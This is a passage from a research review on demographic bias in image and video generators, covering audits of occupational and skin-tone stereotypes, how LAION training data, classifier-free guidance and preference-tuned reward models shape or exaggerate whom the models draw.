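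Tang and colleagues then specified the bystander's gender, age or regional appearance in the prompt and counted how often that person helped, for example by reaching out or phoning for assistance. Men helped in 61.5% of the images and women in 55.6%. Older bystanders helped more often (64.9%) than middle-aged (61.6%) or young ones (55.6%), and dark-skinned bystanders helped slightly more often than lighter-skinned ones. These gaps are modest, and the groups the models draw most often were not always the ones shown helping most.

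The gender gap varied widely between models. The score for Seedream 5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, implies that bystanders of one gender helped about 2.6 times as often as those of the other, while for GPT Image 1.5 the ratio was only 1.08. On average, the gap within a single model was about three times the gap in the pooled results. The most likely explanation is that women helped more often than men in some models and less often in others, so the gaps partly cancelled out when the results were pooled.

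### Income and skin tone

Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, also tested the link between poverty and dark skin, using three commercial image generators and 210 occupations. Each prompt asked for a portrait, in the style of a government ID photo, of someone in the occupation "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". A stricter version of each prompt also asked for no make-up, a neutral expression and a plain background. Generating one image per combination gave 2,515 usable portraits. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rated each portrait's skin tone on the Monk scale, where 10 is darkest.

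| Generator | High income: average tone | Low income: average tone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 |

For the same occupation, all three generators gave people from poorer families darker skin. For Gemini and GPT-5, the difference was more than one and a half times the typical spread within each income group, which is very large by social science standards. But the shift was from light to medium tones. Even among the low-income portraits, 60% to 84% had one of the five lightest shades, so dark-skinned people were a minority in both groups.

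GPT-5 mini, the rater, was off by 0.93 shades on average on photographs of real people, and it could conceivably rate skin as darker when clothes are shabby or the light is dim. The stricter prompts remove some of those cues, but the differences shrank only slightly, to 1.43 for Gemini, 1.52 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for Grok, a change small enough to be chance.

Every prompt mentioned an income, so there is no neutral portrait to show whether "low income" darkens the default face, "high income" lightens it, or both. The prompts also described the income of the person's family, not the person's own earnings. The models varied surgeons' skin tone with family income, even though a surgeon "from a low income family" can be well paid.

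### Which job stereotypes hold across models

The most consistent finding in this literature is that image generators show nurses as women. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues generated 3,000 portraits of nurses with six open models and five prompt wordings, and none showed a man. In *T2IBias* (2025), by Sufian, Distante and colleagues, nine raters labelled images from five open models and identified all or nearly all of the nurses and caregivers as women. About 87% of US nurses are women, so the models exaggerate a real majority and leave out men almost or entirely.

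Image generators show manual workers as almost entirely male, which is close to reality. In Gupta and Brown's audit of four Stable Diffusion versions, 97% to 100% of the pictures of construction workers showed men, and 96% of US construction labourers are men. The range was the same for programmers, but 22% of US programmers are women, so those pictures distort the workforce far more.

The gender of generated surgeons varied by model. Across the five prompt wordings, Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage 2.1 and HiDream-I1-dev generated only men, while 77% of FLUX.1-dev's surgeons were women, compared with 22% of surgeons in the US workforce. Wording also made a large difference for some models. FLUX.1-dev's surgeons were 67% men when the prompt asked for "a corporate portrait" but only 5% men when it asked for "a beautiful portrait".

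Ethnicity varies even more between models. In Sufian and colleagues' pictures, 95% to 99% of the people Qwen-Image drew looked East Asian in every profession except politics, where 98% looked white. Kandinsky 3.0 drew mostly white people, but 75% of its caregivers were Black. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the widest mix, and 27% of its lawyers were Black. So a claim that image generators draw a certain job with a certain ethnicity usually applies to only one or two models.

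Girrbach and colleagues made the broadest comparison with the workforce, covering 365 US occupations. They checked whether each model exaggerated each job's gender majority. The results below are recalculated separately for the 187 jobs in which most workers are men and the 178 in which most are women.

| Model | Male-majority jobs drawn as more male | Female-majority jobs drawn as more female |
|---|---|---|
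| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

A general bias towards men seems to strengthen the stereotype in male-majority jobs and weaken it in female-majority ones. If the models simply exaggerated the workforce's gender imbalances, both columns would be high. In the two Stable Diffusion Medium models, most female-majority jobs had a smaller share of women than in reality.

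Gupta and Brown's audit found a much stronger version of this pattern. Men made up 57.6% of the people pictured in ten traditionally female jobs. Women were 22% of the social workers in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images, but are 82% of social workers in the workforce. They were 31% of the hair stylists in Stable Diffusion XL's images, compared with 92% in the workforce. Newer versions did not improve steadily. Across the ten jobs, the share of men was 65.5% in Stable Diffusion XL and 45.2% in the later version 3 Medium.

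Other studies don't fit well with reversals that large. Sufian and colleagues' raters saw mostly women among the teachers from most of their models, while Gupta and Brown counted 76% to 83% men among the teachers from three of their models. The difference in models may fully explain this. But Gupta and Brown relied on DeepFace, which makes more errors on gender than its rivals, and used a setting that makes it label an image even when it finds no face. One of them checked 50 images by hand and found 48 labels correct, which is reassuring, but 50 images are too few to test each job. Girrbach and colleagues used different software and also found that Stable Diffusion underrepresents women in many jobs held mostly by women, so that finding is well supported. It is much less certain how often Stable Diffusion shows mostly men in those jobs.

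Nearly all of these comparisons use US figures. *BAFIS* compared pictures from five models with German employment statistics and also found systematic skews, but its standard bias measures agreed only partly with people's judgments of how biased the pictures were.

The same model can also skew towards women when the prompt names a job and towards men when it describes a scene. In Vandewiele and colleagues' portraits, 91% of FLUX.1-dev's paramedics were women. In Tang and colleagues' images of fires, floods and car accidents, the same model's skew towards men was equivalent to about 95 men in every 100 people. An audit of only its portraits of medical staff would not have revealed this skew towards men.

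## How much of an image model's default comes from its training data?

The non-profit LAION has published several very large lists of web images, each image paired with the text that a website attached to it. Developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on these lists, so outsiders can compare the images those models generate with their training data.

### Who appears in the training pictures

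LAION-400M contains about 400 million pairs of images and captions. Girrbach and colleagues used software to draw a box around every person in their copy of it. About 200 million boxes remained after they discarded those too small to judge. A purpose-built classifier then labelled about 42% of the boxes as men and 35% as women. The rest had no clear gender or contained several people. Among boxes with one clear gender, men made up about 55%.

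White people appeared in about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. The classifier marked ethnicity as unclear in more than half of the boxes, so White people appeared in a majority of the boxes it could label.

Only 17% of the images show both men and women. A caption describes a whole image rather than one person in it, so when an image shows only men or only women, a model can associate the words in the caption with that gender.

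Girrbach and colleagues searched the dataset's captions for 63 words related to crime. Compared with the whole dataset, the matching images had a 57% higher share of men, a 51% higher share of Black people, and roughly triple the share of Middle Eastern people. The share of White people was 22% lower. These associations are a plausible source of the dark-skinned "thugs" and brown-skinned "terrorists" that Bianchi and colleagues got from an early version of Stable Diffusion.

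LAION-5B is a later and much larger collection. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about one million links from its English and multilingual parts and retrieved 464,161 images containing 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. FairFace classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and DeepFace more than 70%. Both programs classified 50% to 60% of the faces as White and found people aged 20 to 39 heavily overrepresented. The multilingual part was only slightly more varied in ethnicity than the English part, and a larger share of its faces were classified as male.

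The study gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but that covers only chance in a random sample. More than half of the links failed, and the missing images may differ from the others. The two face programs' results also differ by much more than half a point. The study is therefore reliable on the direction of the skews but not on their exact sizes.

The audit also classified facial expressions and measured how strongly each was associated with each group, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association and 1 means the greatest possible overlap. Men and anger scored 0.42, which implies that about 76% of angry faces are male if 59% of all faces are. Anger and disgust were rarer among people under 30.

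These patterns resemble the mostly male, older people that eight open models drew for "an angry person". The match is weaker for other emotions. Older people were underrepresented among the fearful and sad faces in LAION-5B, yet the models drew older people when prompted with "fearful" and "sad". The comparison is loose because the developers of several of these models may have used other data, and a face that software classifies as angry may not have the word "angry" in its caption.

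### Comparing captions with generated pictures

The overall 55% majority of men in the training data cannot by itself explain why a model draws men, or women, almost every time. It is also the wrong figure for most prompts, because a model learns separately what tends to appear with each word. Girrbach and colleagues therefore tested, in four steps, whether a word's gender skew in the data predicts the skew in a model's pictures for that word.

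1. They collected words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept those that occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M.
2. For each word, they found every caption containing it, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.
3. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 for "a picture of a sailor" and so on, aiming for 100 images per word that each showed exactly one person of clear gender. They then calculated the share of women again.
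4. They plotted each word as a point, with its share in the data on one axis and its share in the model's pictures on the other, and fitted a straight line.

The line explained 64% of the variance between words for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. The figure would be near zero if the training data had no effect on the pictures, and 100% if the data determined them completely and linearly.

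A similar test on CLIP, which does not generate images, measured whether the model's embedding of each word was closer to pictures of women or to pictures of men. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variance, depending on the pictures used, and the fit was best with pictures from LAION.

This is the best available evidence that the skews of a large image generator follow its data, but the test measures only how well the data predict differences between words. The line would fit equally well if a model drew 20 percentage points fewer women for every word. The result therefore applies to associations, such as "sailor" with men, and doesn't show how much of the default for "a person" comes from the data.

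A correlation also cannot show that the captions caused the skew. Stable Diffusion 1 encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder that OpenAI trained on undisclosed data. That encoder presumably picked up many of the same stereotypes from the web, so part of the 64% may come from it. The two generators are old, and they were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, whereas the caption counts come from LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues expect the two collections to be similar, which is reasonable, but substituting one for the other adds some error.

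Some of the variation that the straight-line fit leaves unexplained is sampling noise. Some may come from indirect links, as when a word rarely appears with women but often appears beside another word that does appear with them. The unexplained variation therefore doesn't necessarily come from the model's design. Fitting curves instead of a straight line raised the explained share by only one to three percentage points.

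The test was inconclusive for ethnicity because too few captions paired the words with images of people who were not White. So there is no comparable figure for the light-skinned default, although the White majority in the data is consistent with that default.

### Why models seem to exaggerate their data

An image model's pictures can be more skewed than its training images, which is odd if the model learns to imitate those images. Seshadri and colleagues called this the amplification paradox. The main explanation, which their earlier example of engineers shows, is that training captions often mention a person's gender, while the prompts in bias tests deliberately leave it out.

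This matters because people mention gender most when it is unexpected. In the training captions, 68% of the images of female mechanics came with a word that gave the person's gender, compared with 30% of the images of male mechanics. Suppose that a quarter of all the images of mechanics showed women. Among those whose captions gave no gender, the share would be only

(0.25 × 0.32) / (0.25 × 0.32 + 0.75 × 0.70) = 13%.

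A model that reproduces its data perfectly would then draw about 13% women for "a mechanic". An auditor who compared that figure with the 25% in the full training set would report amplification.

Seshadri and colleagues tested the explanation on 62 occupations, generating 500 images for each of four prompts per occupation. They changed only which training images they compared with the generated ones. First they removed captions that mention gender. Then they selected the 500 captions worded most like the prompt. The second step also helped with words that have several meanings. "President" in a caption may mean the head of a company, but the model drew heads of state.

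| Training images used for comparison | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the job | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Captions that give no gender | 8.66 points | 7.97 points |
| Captions most like the prompt | 6.76 points | 6.01 points |
| Captions most like the prompt that give no gender | 4.35 points | 3.59 points |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears, and the size of the remainder depends on the prompt. Version 1.4 had 1.11 points of amplification left with the prompt "a photo of the face of" someone, which could be due to chance, and 8.72 points with "a portrait photo of" someone.

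A last test used the training captions themselves as prompts, and the amplification fell to 0.68 points. The figure is this low partly because many of the captions state the person's gender, which the model followed 98% of the time. For captions that give no gender, the amplification was 2.05 points. That is still small, but detailed captions may hint at gender through clothes or activities, which leaves less to the model's default.

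Seshadri and colleagues excluded jobs where the training data and the generated pictures leaned towards opposite genders, so their averages do not cover every way a model can depart from its data. For the jobs they compared, the results suggest that these two models mostly reproduced the gender balance in their training data.

This doesn't make the pictures less skewed, since a user who asks for an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten, but it changes where a developer might look for a remedy. Adding images of female engineers would do little for a prompt that gives no gender if every new image were captioned "female engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people type.

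### How generation can sharpen a mild skew

Training is not the only possible source of a skew. Most diffusion models, the kind that start from noise and remove it step by step, also use a technique called classifier-free guidance to make pictures match the prompt more closely. At each step, the model makes two predictions of the noise it should remove, one using the prompt and one using an empty prompt. The software then combines them:

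guided prediction = empty + w × (prompted − empty).

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, it exaggerates whatever the prompt changed. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses 7.5 by default, and users can often change it.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give the usual idealised account of the result. The probability of a picture is proportional to its probability under the empty prompt, multiplied by the likelihood of the prompt given that picture, raised to the power w. If all pictures of a group fit the prompt equally well, the same rule holds for the group's share:

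share ∝ prior × likelihood^w.

The prior is the group's share of pictures under the empty prompt, and the likelihood measures how well the prompt fits pictures of that group. Suppose women and men have equal priors and the prompt fits pictures of women 1.5 times as well as pictures of men. At a guidance scale of w = 1, 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 60% of the pictures show women. With the same model and training data, raising w to 7.5 increases the ratio of women to men to 1.5^7.5, or about 21 to 1, so about 95% of the pictures show women.

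The prior matters too. The table applies the formula to three invented prompts.

| Women under the empty prompt | Women at w = 1 | Women at w = 3 | Women at w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 77% | 95% |
| 60% | 65% | 74% | 88% |
| 60% | 55% | 45% | 24% |

In the last row, the pictures are mostly of women without guidance but mostly of men with strong guidance. This happens because guidance increases the difference from the empty prompt, and this prompt starts at 55% women, below the empty prompt's 60%. The last two rows show how two similar phrases, only ten points apart without guidance, could end up with opposite majorities.

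This account describes real generators only roughly. Pictures within a group do not all fit a prompt equally well. The formula also describes a target at each level of noise, which a sequence of guided steps does not necessarily reach. In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe the account as an idealised interpretation that holds locally. How far guidance shifts group shares in practice therefore has to be measured.

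### What happens when researchers change the settings

Kim and colleagues first used a toy dataset whose skew they controlled. They coloured handwritten digits red or green, with the share of red rising from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, and trained a small diffusion model on them. Without guidance, the shares of red in the model's output were within about 2 percentage points of those in the training data. The gap grew as they raised the guidance scale. This is a true experiment, unlike the comparison of captions and pictures, but digits are much simpler than people.

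They then tested real generators on 33 occupations at five guidance scales each. In FLUX.2, the share of women in a job differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the scales where it was highest and lowest. That is substantial, though smaller than the 35-point jump in the idealised example. FLUX.2 was tested on a different range of scales, only 1 to 5, and many jobs start out so skewed that the share of women has little room to change.

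Stronger guidance did not always exaggerate the majority. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance scales for 25 jobs with US labour statistics, using four phrasings of each prompt. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance exaggerated the real-world majority for 96.2% of the prompts about mostly male jobs but only 39.6% of those about mostly female jobs. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75.0% and 70.8%. This may help explain why the five open models compared above with the US workforce exaggerated male majorities more often than female ones.

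Kim and colleagues' explanation resembles the last row of the table. They found the share of women at which guidance makes no difference, which in the idealised account is the share under the empty prompt. This balance point was 61% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2, so guidance tends to push any prompt with a lower share towards men. When they shifted the empty prompt's embedding towards "male", the balance point fell to 52% and 50%, and the imbalance between male and female jobs shrank. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they intervened on the suspected cause.

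It is surprising that models presumably trained on web images lean towards women under the empty prompt, since LAION leans towards men. Kim and colleagues suspect that the developers rebalanced the data or changed the training objective to compensate, but they could not check because neither model's training data nor its training method is public. Those of the current commercial generators aren't public either. LAION may therefore be a poor guide to all these models, and nobody outside the companies can repeat the caption test on them.

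Guidance did not shift ethnicity in a consistent direction. In Stable Diffusion 3, Kim and colleagues found that the largest ethnic group's share grew for some jobs and shrank for others, and sometimes two groups' shares grew at once.

Guidance also accounts for only part of the total skew. Kim and colleagues measured how far each job's share of women was from 50% at the guidance scale where the gap was widest. The average for FLUX.2 was 44.3 points, or a split of about 94 to 6. A correction that made the shares vary less across scales reduced this to 36.0 points, or about 86 to 14. The correction did not fully remove the effect of guidance, but most of the skew evidently remains when guidance has much less influence.

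The balance differs by job. Rahman and colleagues examined three prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a small model that predicts how CLIP would score the gender of the finished picture. Lawyers looked strongly male and librarians strongly female at every scale, while scientists stayed near an even split. The same correction roughly halved the largest gap for lawyers but reduced it only slightly for librarians. Each job had only one phrasing, so these results illustrate the variation but don't show how common each pattern is.

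The number of denoising steps also affects the skew. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, which means the share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. The skew kept growing long after image quality had stopped improving.

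In smaller models trained on data with a known skew, Roos and colleagues could make the same model more or less biased than its data by changing the settings. This complicates any claim that a model "amplifies" the bias in its data, because the result can depend on settings that an auditor leaves unchanged and may not report. They hypothesize that taking few steps introduces numerical errors that push some pictures towards rarer results.

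### Training on generated images

Generated pictures now circulate on the web, and developers may use them to train new models. If guidance or other settings exaggerated a skew in those pictures, a new model could learn the larger skew and exaggerate it further.

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea. They took about 2.8 million captioned images and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a replacement for each one from its caption. They then trained versions of CLIP on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the images were generated. They did something similar with image-captioning models.

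The bias did not consistently grow as the share of generated images rose. The gap between how well CLIP found images of men and of women narrowed, while the gap between age groups widened. The gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same in one test, and about half of the results showed no clear trend. One captioning model's descriptions revealed more about people's skin tone as the share grew, but another's did not.

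Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for these reassuring results. In a labelled sample of the original images, 3,166 showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin, so replacing them with similarly skewed images would change little. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also often blurred faces, which may have kept the new models from learning much about gender or age. If so, the results may not hold for newer generators, which render faces better. The experiment also covered only one round of replacement, and the models it trained do not generate images.

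More recent work from other fields gives more reason for concern. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained medical models, including some that produce images, on generated data. In each of four rounds, they started again from the original model and trained it only on the previous round's output. Rare findings disappeared, and the patients in the data became heavily middle-aged and male.

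Training only on generated data is an extreme case, since a web collection would still contain many photographs. When He and colleagues mixed in real data and filtered the generated data for quality, much of the variety remained. Generating more data alone did not prevent the decline.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found a related pattern in language models trained repeatedly on generated biographies. Differences in how the models treated demographic groups grew while the usual measures of text quality stayed stable or improved. If image generators behave the same way, a developer who checks only picture quality would miss the change. None of these experiments retrained a general-purpose image generator on its own pictures and then counted whom it drew for "a person", so the effect on that default is unknown.

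## What does preference tuning add to image and video models?

After training a generator on captioned images, many developers train it further on people's preferences. This preference tuning makes pictures look better and follow the prompt more closely. It can also change which people the model draws, because raters choosing between two pictures respond partly to the person shown.

Preference tuning is common. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the documentation of the 18 open models on a popular leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had gone through preference tuning, three had not, and the other five were unclear.

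### From human choices to a tuned generator

Preference tuning starts with people comparing pictures. For the Pick-a-Pic dataset, users of a web app typed prompts and clicked whichever of two generated pictures they preferred. For the HPDv2 dataset, annotators ranked groups of pictures made from the same prompt.

People are too slow to judge every picture a generator makes during training, so developers train a reward model to predict which pictures people would choose. The model takes a prompt and a picture and returns a single score, which should be higher for pictures people chose than for those they rejected. Developers made the reward model PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP on the Pick-a-Pic dataset, and HPSv2.0 by fine-tuning CLIP on HPDv2. ImageReward, another widely used reward model, is based on BLIP.

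The generator then makes new pictures, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the generator to make high-scoring pictures more likely. If raters slightly preferred pictures of women and the reward model learned this preference, the generator would produce more pictures of women, even though nobody asked for that.

Developers also use such scores to pick the best of several pictures, rank generators and filter training images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a filter that helped select training images for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. Images whose captions mention women were more likely than average to pass the strictest commonly used cutoff, and images whose captions mention men were less likely. The ratings used to build the filter came mainly from English-speaking photographers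 and Western AI enthusiasts. Such filtering may be one reason the two generators Kim and colleagues tested lean towards women when given an empty prompt.

### How a small preference becomes a large skew

If training pursued reward alone, the generator could end up making only the few kinds of picture that score highest. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

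average reward − β × distance from the original model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every picture the same probability and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. As *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) sets out, the model that maximises this objective produces each picture x with probability

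tuned(x) ∝ original(x) × exp(reward(x) / β).

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) contains a short proof for β = 1, and the same steps work for any β. The objective equals a constant minus β times the distance between the tuned model and the distribution in the formula, so it is highest when that distance is zero and the two are identical.

Suppose a model draws women 60% of the time and men 40%, and every picture of a woman scores 0.1 higher than every picture of a man. With β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the ratio of women to men by exp(0.1 / 0.05) = exp(2), or about 7.4. The ratio rises from 1.5 to about 11, so about 92% of the pictures show women. The table gives the results for other starting shares and penalties, with the same 0.1 gap.

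| Women before tuning | β = 0.2 (strong penalty) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 (weak penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 52% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% | 94% |

Preference tuning can strengthen a majority or reverse it, depending on which group the reward favours. A reward model that favours neither group leaves their shares unchanged, so it would not correct an existing skew. A group that the original model never draws stays at zero, however strongly the reward favours it.

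In practice, rewards also vary within each group, and the exponential gives the top-scoring pictures far more weight than the rest. Suppose women and men start with equal shares and equal average rewards, but the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.10 for women and 0.05 for men. If the rewards follow a bell curve and β is 0.05, about 82% of the pictures end up showing women, because more of the top-scoring pictures show women. An audit that compares only average scores would not detect this shift.

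Real tuning follows the formula only roughly. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) shows that simply adding the penalty when tuning a diffusion model produces a somewhat different distribution from the formula's, because tuning changes what the model does with the starting noise but not how often each noise pattern occurs. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) reports that current methods typically only approximate the penalty. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that pushing hard for reward risks mode collapse, where the pictures become nearly identical, and reward hacking, where the model scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward. The formula explains why a small preference can have a large effect, but it can't reliably predict the shares a tuned model will produce.

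### Raters prefer attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues tested whether people mistake an attractive face for a good image. They asked 47 people to rank 20 sets of four faces each and told them all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. The researchers could then compare pairs of photographs that should be of similar technical quality. After ranking each set, the raters scored the faces for attractiveness from 0 to 100. They tended to rank the photograph of the person they found more attractive as the better image.

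Some raters were told to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". The bias appeared in both groups but was larger under the aesthetic instruction.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers used the raters' choices to simulate a leaderboard. They matched attractive AI-generated faces (average rating 68) against less attractive real ones (34). The AI faces led by 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. The lead was 131 points under the aesthetic instruction and 117 under the fidelity instruction, so the better wording reduced it only slightly. The researchers deliberately chose a wide gap in attractiveness, and the simulation does not measure how distorted real leaderboards are.

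One weakness is that raters judged attractiveness after ranking the same faces. Someone who had just ranked a face first may have rated it as more attractive to be consistent. The tests of reward models avoid this problem because their attractiveness labels came from other people.

### Reward models learn the same preference

For the main test of reward models, Mannering and colleagues used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one of 40 features at a time in 100 faces. They measured how strongly each edit correlated with the reward models' scores.

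| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest other feature |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes (−0.39) |

Editing a face to make it more attractive may also make it look younger or change something else, so these figures may not reflect attractiveness alone. On unedited photographs, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness. On ordinary pictures from five generators, the correlations for four reward models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, so attractiveness accounts for at most about 12% of the variation in those scores. But tuning repeatedly favours the highest scores, so even a weak preference can build up.

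Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlations for either CLIP or the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, and Mannering and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from training on human preferences. The comparison with CLIP supports this conclusion well because PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started from CLIP. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a poor control because it was also trained on people's ratings.

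ImageReward's low figure fits the finding about instructions. Its annotators had to consider each image's match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and they gave separate ratings before ranking. The correlation with attractiveness disappeared when the researchers supplied a detailed caption for each face. But ImageReward also differs from the other models in its design, so the instructions may not fully explain its low figure.

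Reward models' preference for attractive faces can outweigh obvious flaws in an image. Four reward models gave a higher score to an "attractive" face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, generated by the 2022 model Stable Diffusion 1.5, than to an "unattractive" face from GPT Image 2. This was a single pair of images, chosen as an illustration.

### Younger and more female faces

Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 using HPSv2.1 and a small face-only model using PickScore. In both, predicted attractiveness rose as tuning went on, and the faces became noticeably younger and more female. In the face-only model, faces that had looked non-White often came to look White. These experiments test tuning directly, but both generators are much simpler than current ones.

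A related method, noise optimisation, leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise in small steps to raise the reward. The researchers applied it to the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", with HPSv2.1 as the reward model, and made 5,000 pictures with each generator. On a scale from 0 to 1, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. A reward model that measured how well a picture matches its prompt should have made the faces less attractive.

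The software that predicted attractiveness matched human labels on 81% of test photographs, so small changes in its scores would mean little. But its errors can't explain a rise as large as 0.15 to 0.87.

In a smaller test of 300 PixArt-α faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. All 300 looked White before and after, so this test provides no evidence about ethnicity.

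Preference-tuned generators don't always draw women. Qwen-Image is one of the ten tuned models on the leaderboard, but only 12.7% of its default faces were women in the audit by Wei and colleagues. Its share of women before tuning is unknown, so tuning may have raised or lowered it.

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove attractiveness from the scores. They replaced each score with

adjusted score = score + a × attractiveness + b,

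and chose a and b so that the scores changed as little as possible while revealing as little as possible about attractiveness. They set the two numbers on 1,000 pictures per generator and tested them on 9,000 others. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of reward model and generator, none remained above 0.11.

The correction takes few resources and works on the scores themselves, but the researchers did not tune a generator with the adjusted scores, so its effect on the pictures is unknown. It removes only the effect of attractiveness as their software measures it, so any separate preference for women or young people would remain.

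### Sexualised women and disappearing ethnic groups

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used noise optimisation, with SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. All three models remove the noise in a single step, which makes it practical to calculate how changing the noise would affect the score.

The researchers first tested prompts that stated a gender, such as "full body photo of a female person", often with an ethnicity or an everyday activity such as eating a pizza. None of the prompts asked for sexual content. Software sorted the pictures into four levels of sexual content, and the researchers counted every picture above the lowest level as sexualised, including mildly sexual ones. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of sexualised pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The amount of bare skin rose 2.3 times as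 much for women as for men.

The Pick-a-Pic data is a plausible source, because anonymous users chose the prompts and the winning pictures, and some of them presumably wanted sexual images. The experiment did not test this.

The second test, on ethnicity and gender, needed more preparation because these generators rarely draw, for example, a Black woman from prompts such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The researchers therefore searched for noise that would produce these less common results.

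1. They used another generator, FLUX.1-dev, to make reference pictures from a prompt that named the ethnicity, gender and job.
2. They adjusted the noise for 200 steps to bring the picture closer to those references, using a prompt that named the gender and job.
3. They repeated this for another 200 steps with a prompt that named only the job.
4. They then optimised the resulting noise for the reward and compared the person's perceived ethnicity and gender before and after.

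On average, 89.2% of the people who had not looked White at the start looked White after optimisation with HPS, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who had looked White at the start nearly always still did. Optimisation also turned more than 39% of the women into men with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

These percentages do not predict how often an ordinary tuned model would draw White people. The starting noise came from a long search for images the generator seldom produces, so the pictures may have been fragile, and any change might have returned them to the generator's White default. To test this, the researchers reversed the optimisation to lower the reward. Non-White people then kept their perceived ethnicity more often, so fragility alone cannot explain the result.

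The reward models may give images higher scores because they show White people, or because they look like typical pictures of a job, which for these generators usually show White people. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two remaining explanations.

The ethnicity labels also came from CLIP, which HPS is based on, so optimising for HPS might partly have changed how CLIP classifies a face without changing how a person would see it. This is less of a concern with ImageReward, which uses BLIP and still turned 76.1% of non-White people White.

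A separate test, which did not use searched noise, also supports the view that the reward models have ethnic preferences. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of generated pictures that differed mainly in the person's ethnicity or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for negative words such as "dishonest". The models were therefore not simply linking White people with praise.

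For a given job, the scores tended to favour the gender that makes up most of its US workforce. But men still scored higher in many mostly female jobs, while women did not score higher in mostly male ones. This may help explain why the two studies on gender found different effects. Optimising a plain face mostly turned men into women, while optimising pictures of jobs with ImageReward or CLIP often turned women into men. The studies also used different reward models for these results, so the difference in prompts may not be the only reason.

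### Tuning can shift gender either way

Cai and colleagues studied each stage from human choices to a tuned video generator. They first looked at pairs of pictures, one showing a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, people more often chose the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they more often chose the woman for 11 of 18 activities, which is close to chance.

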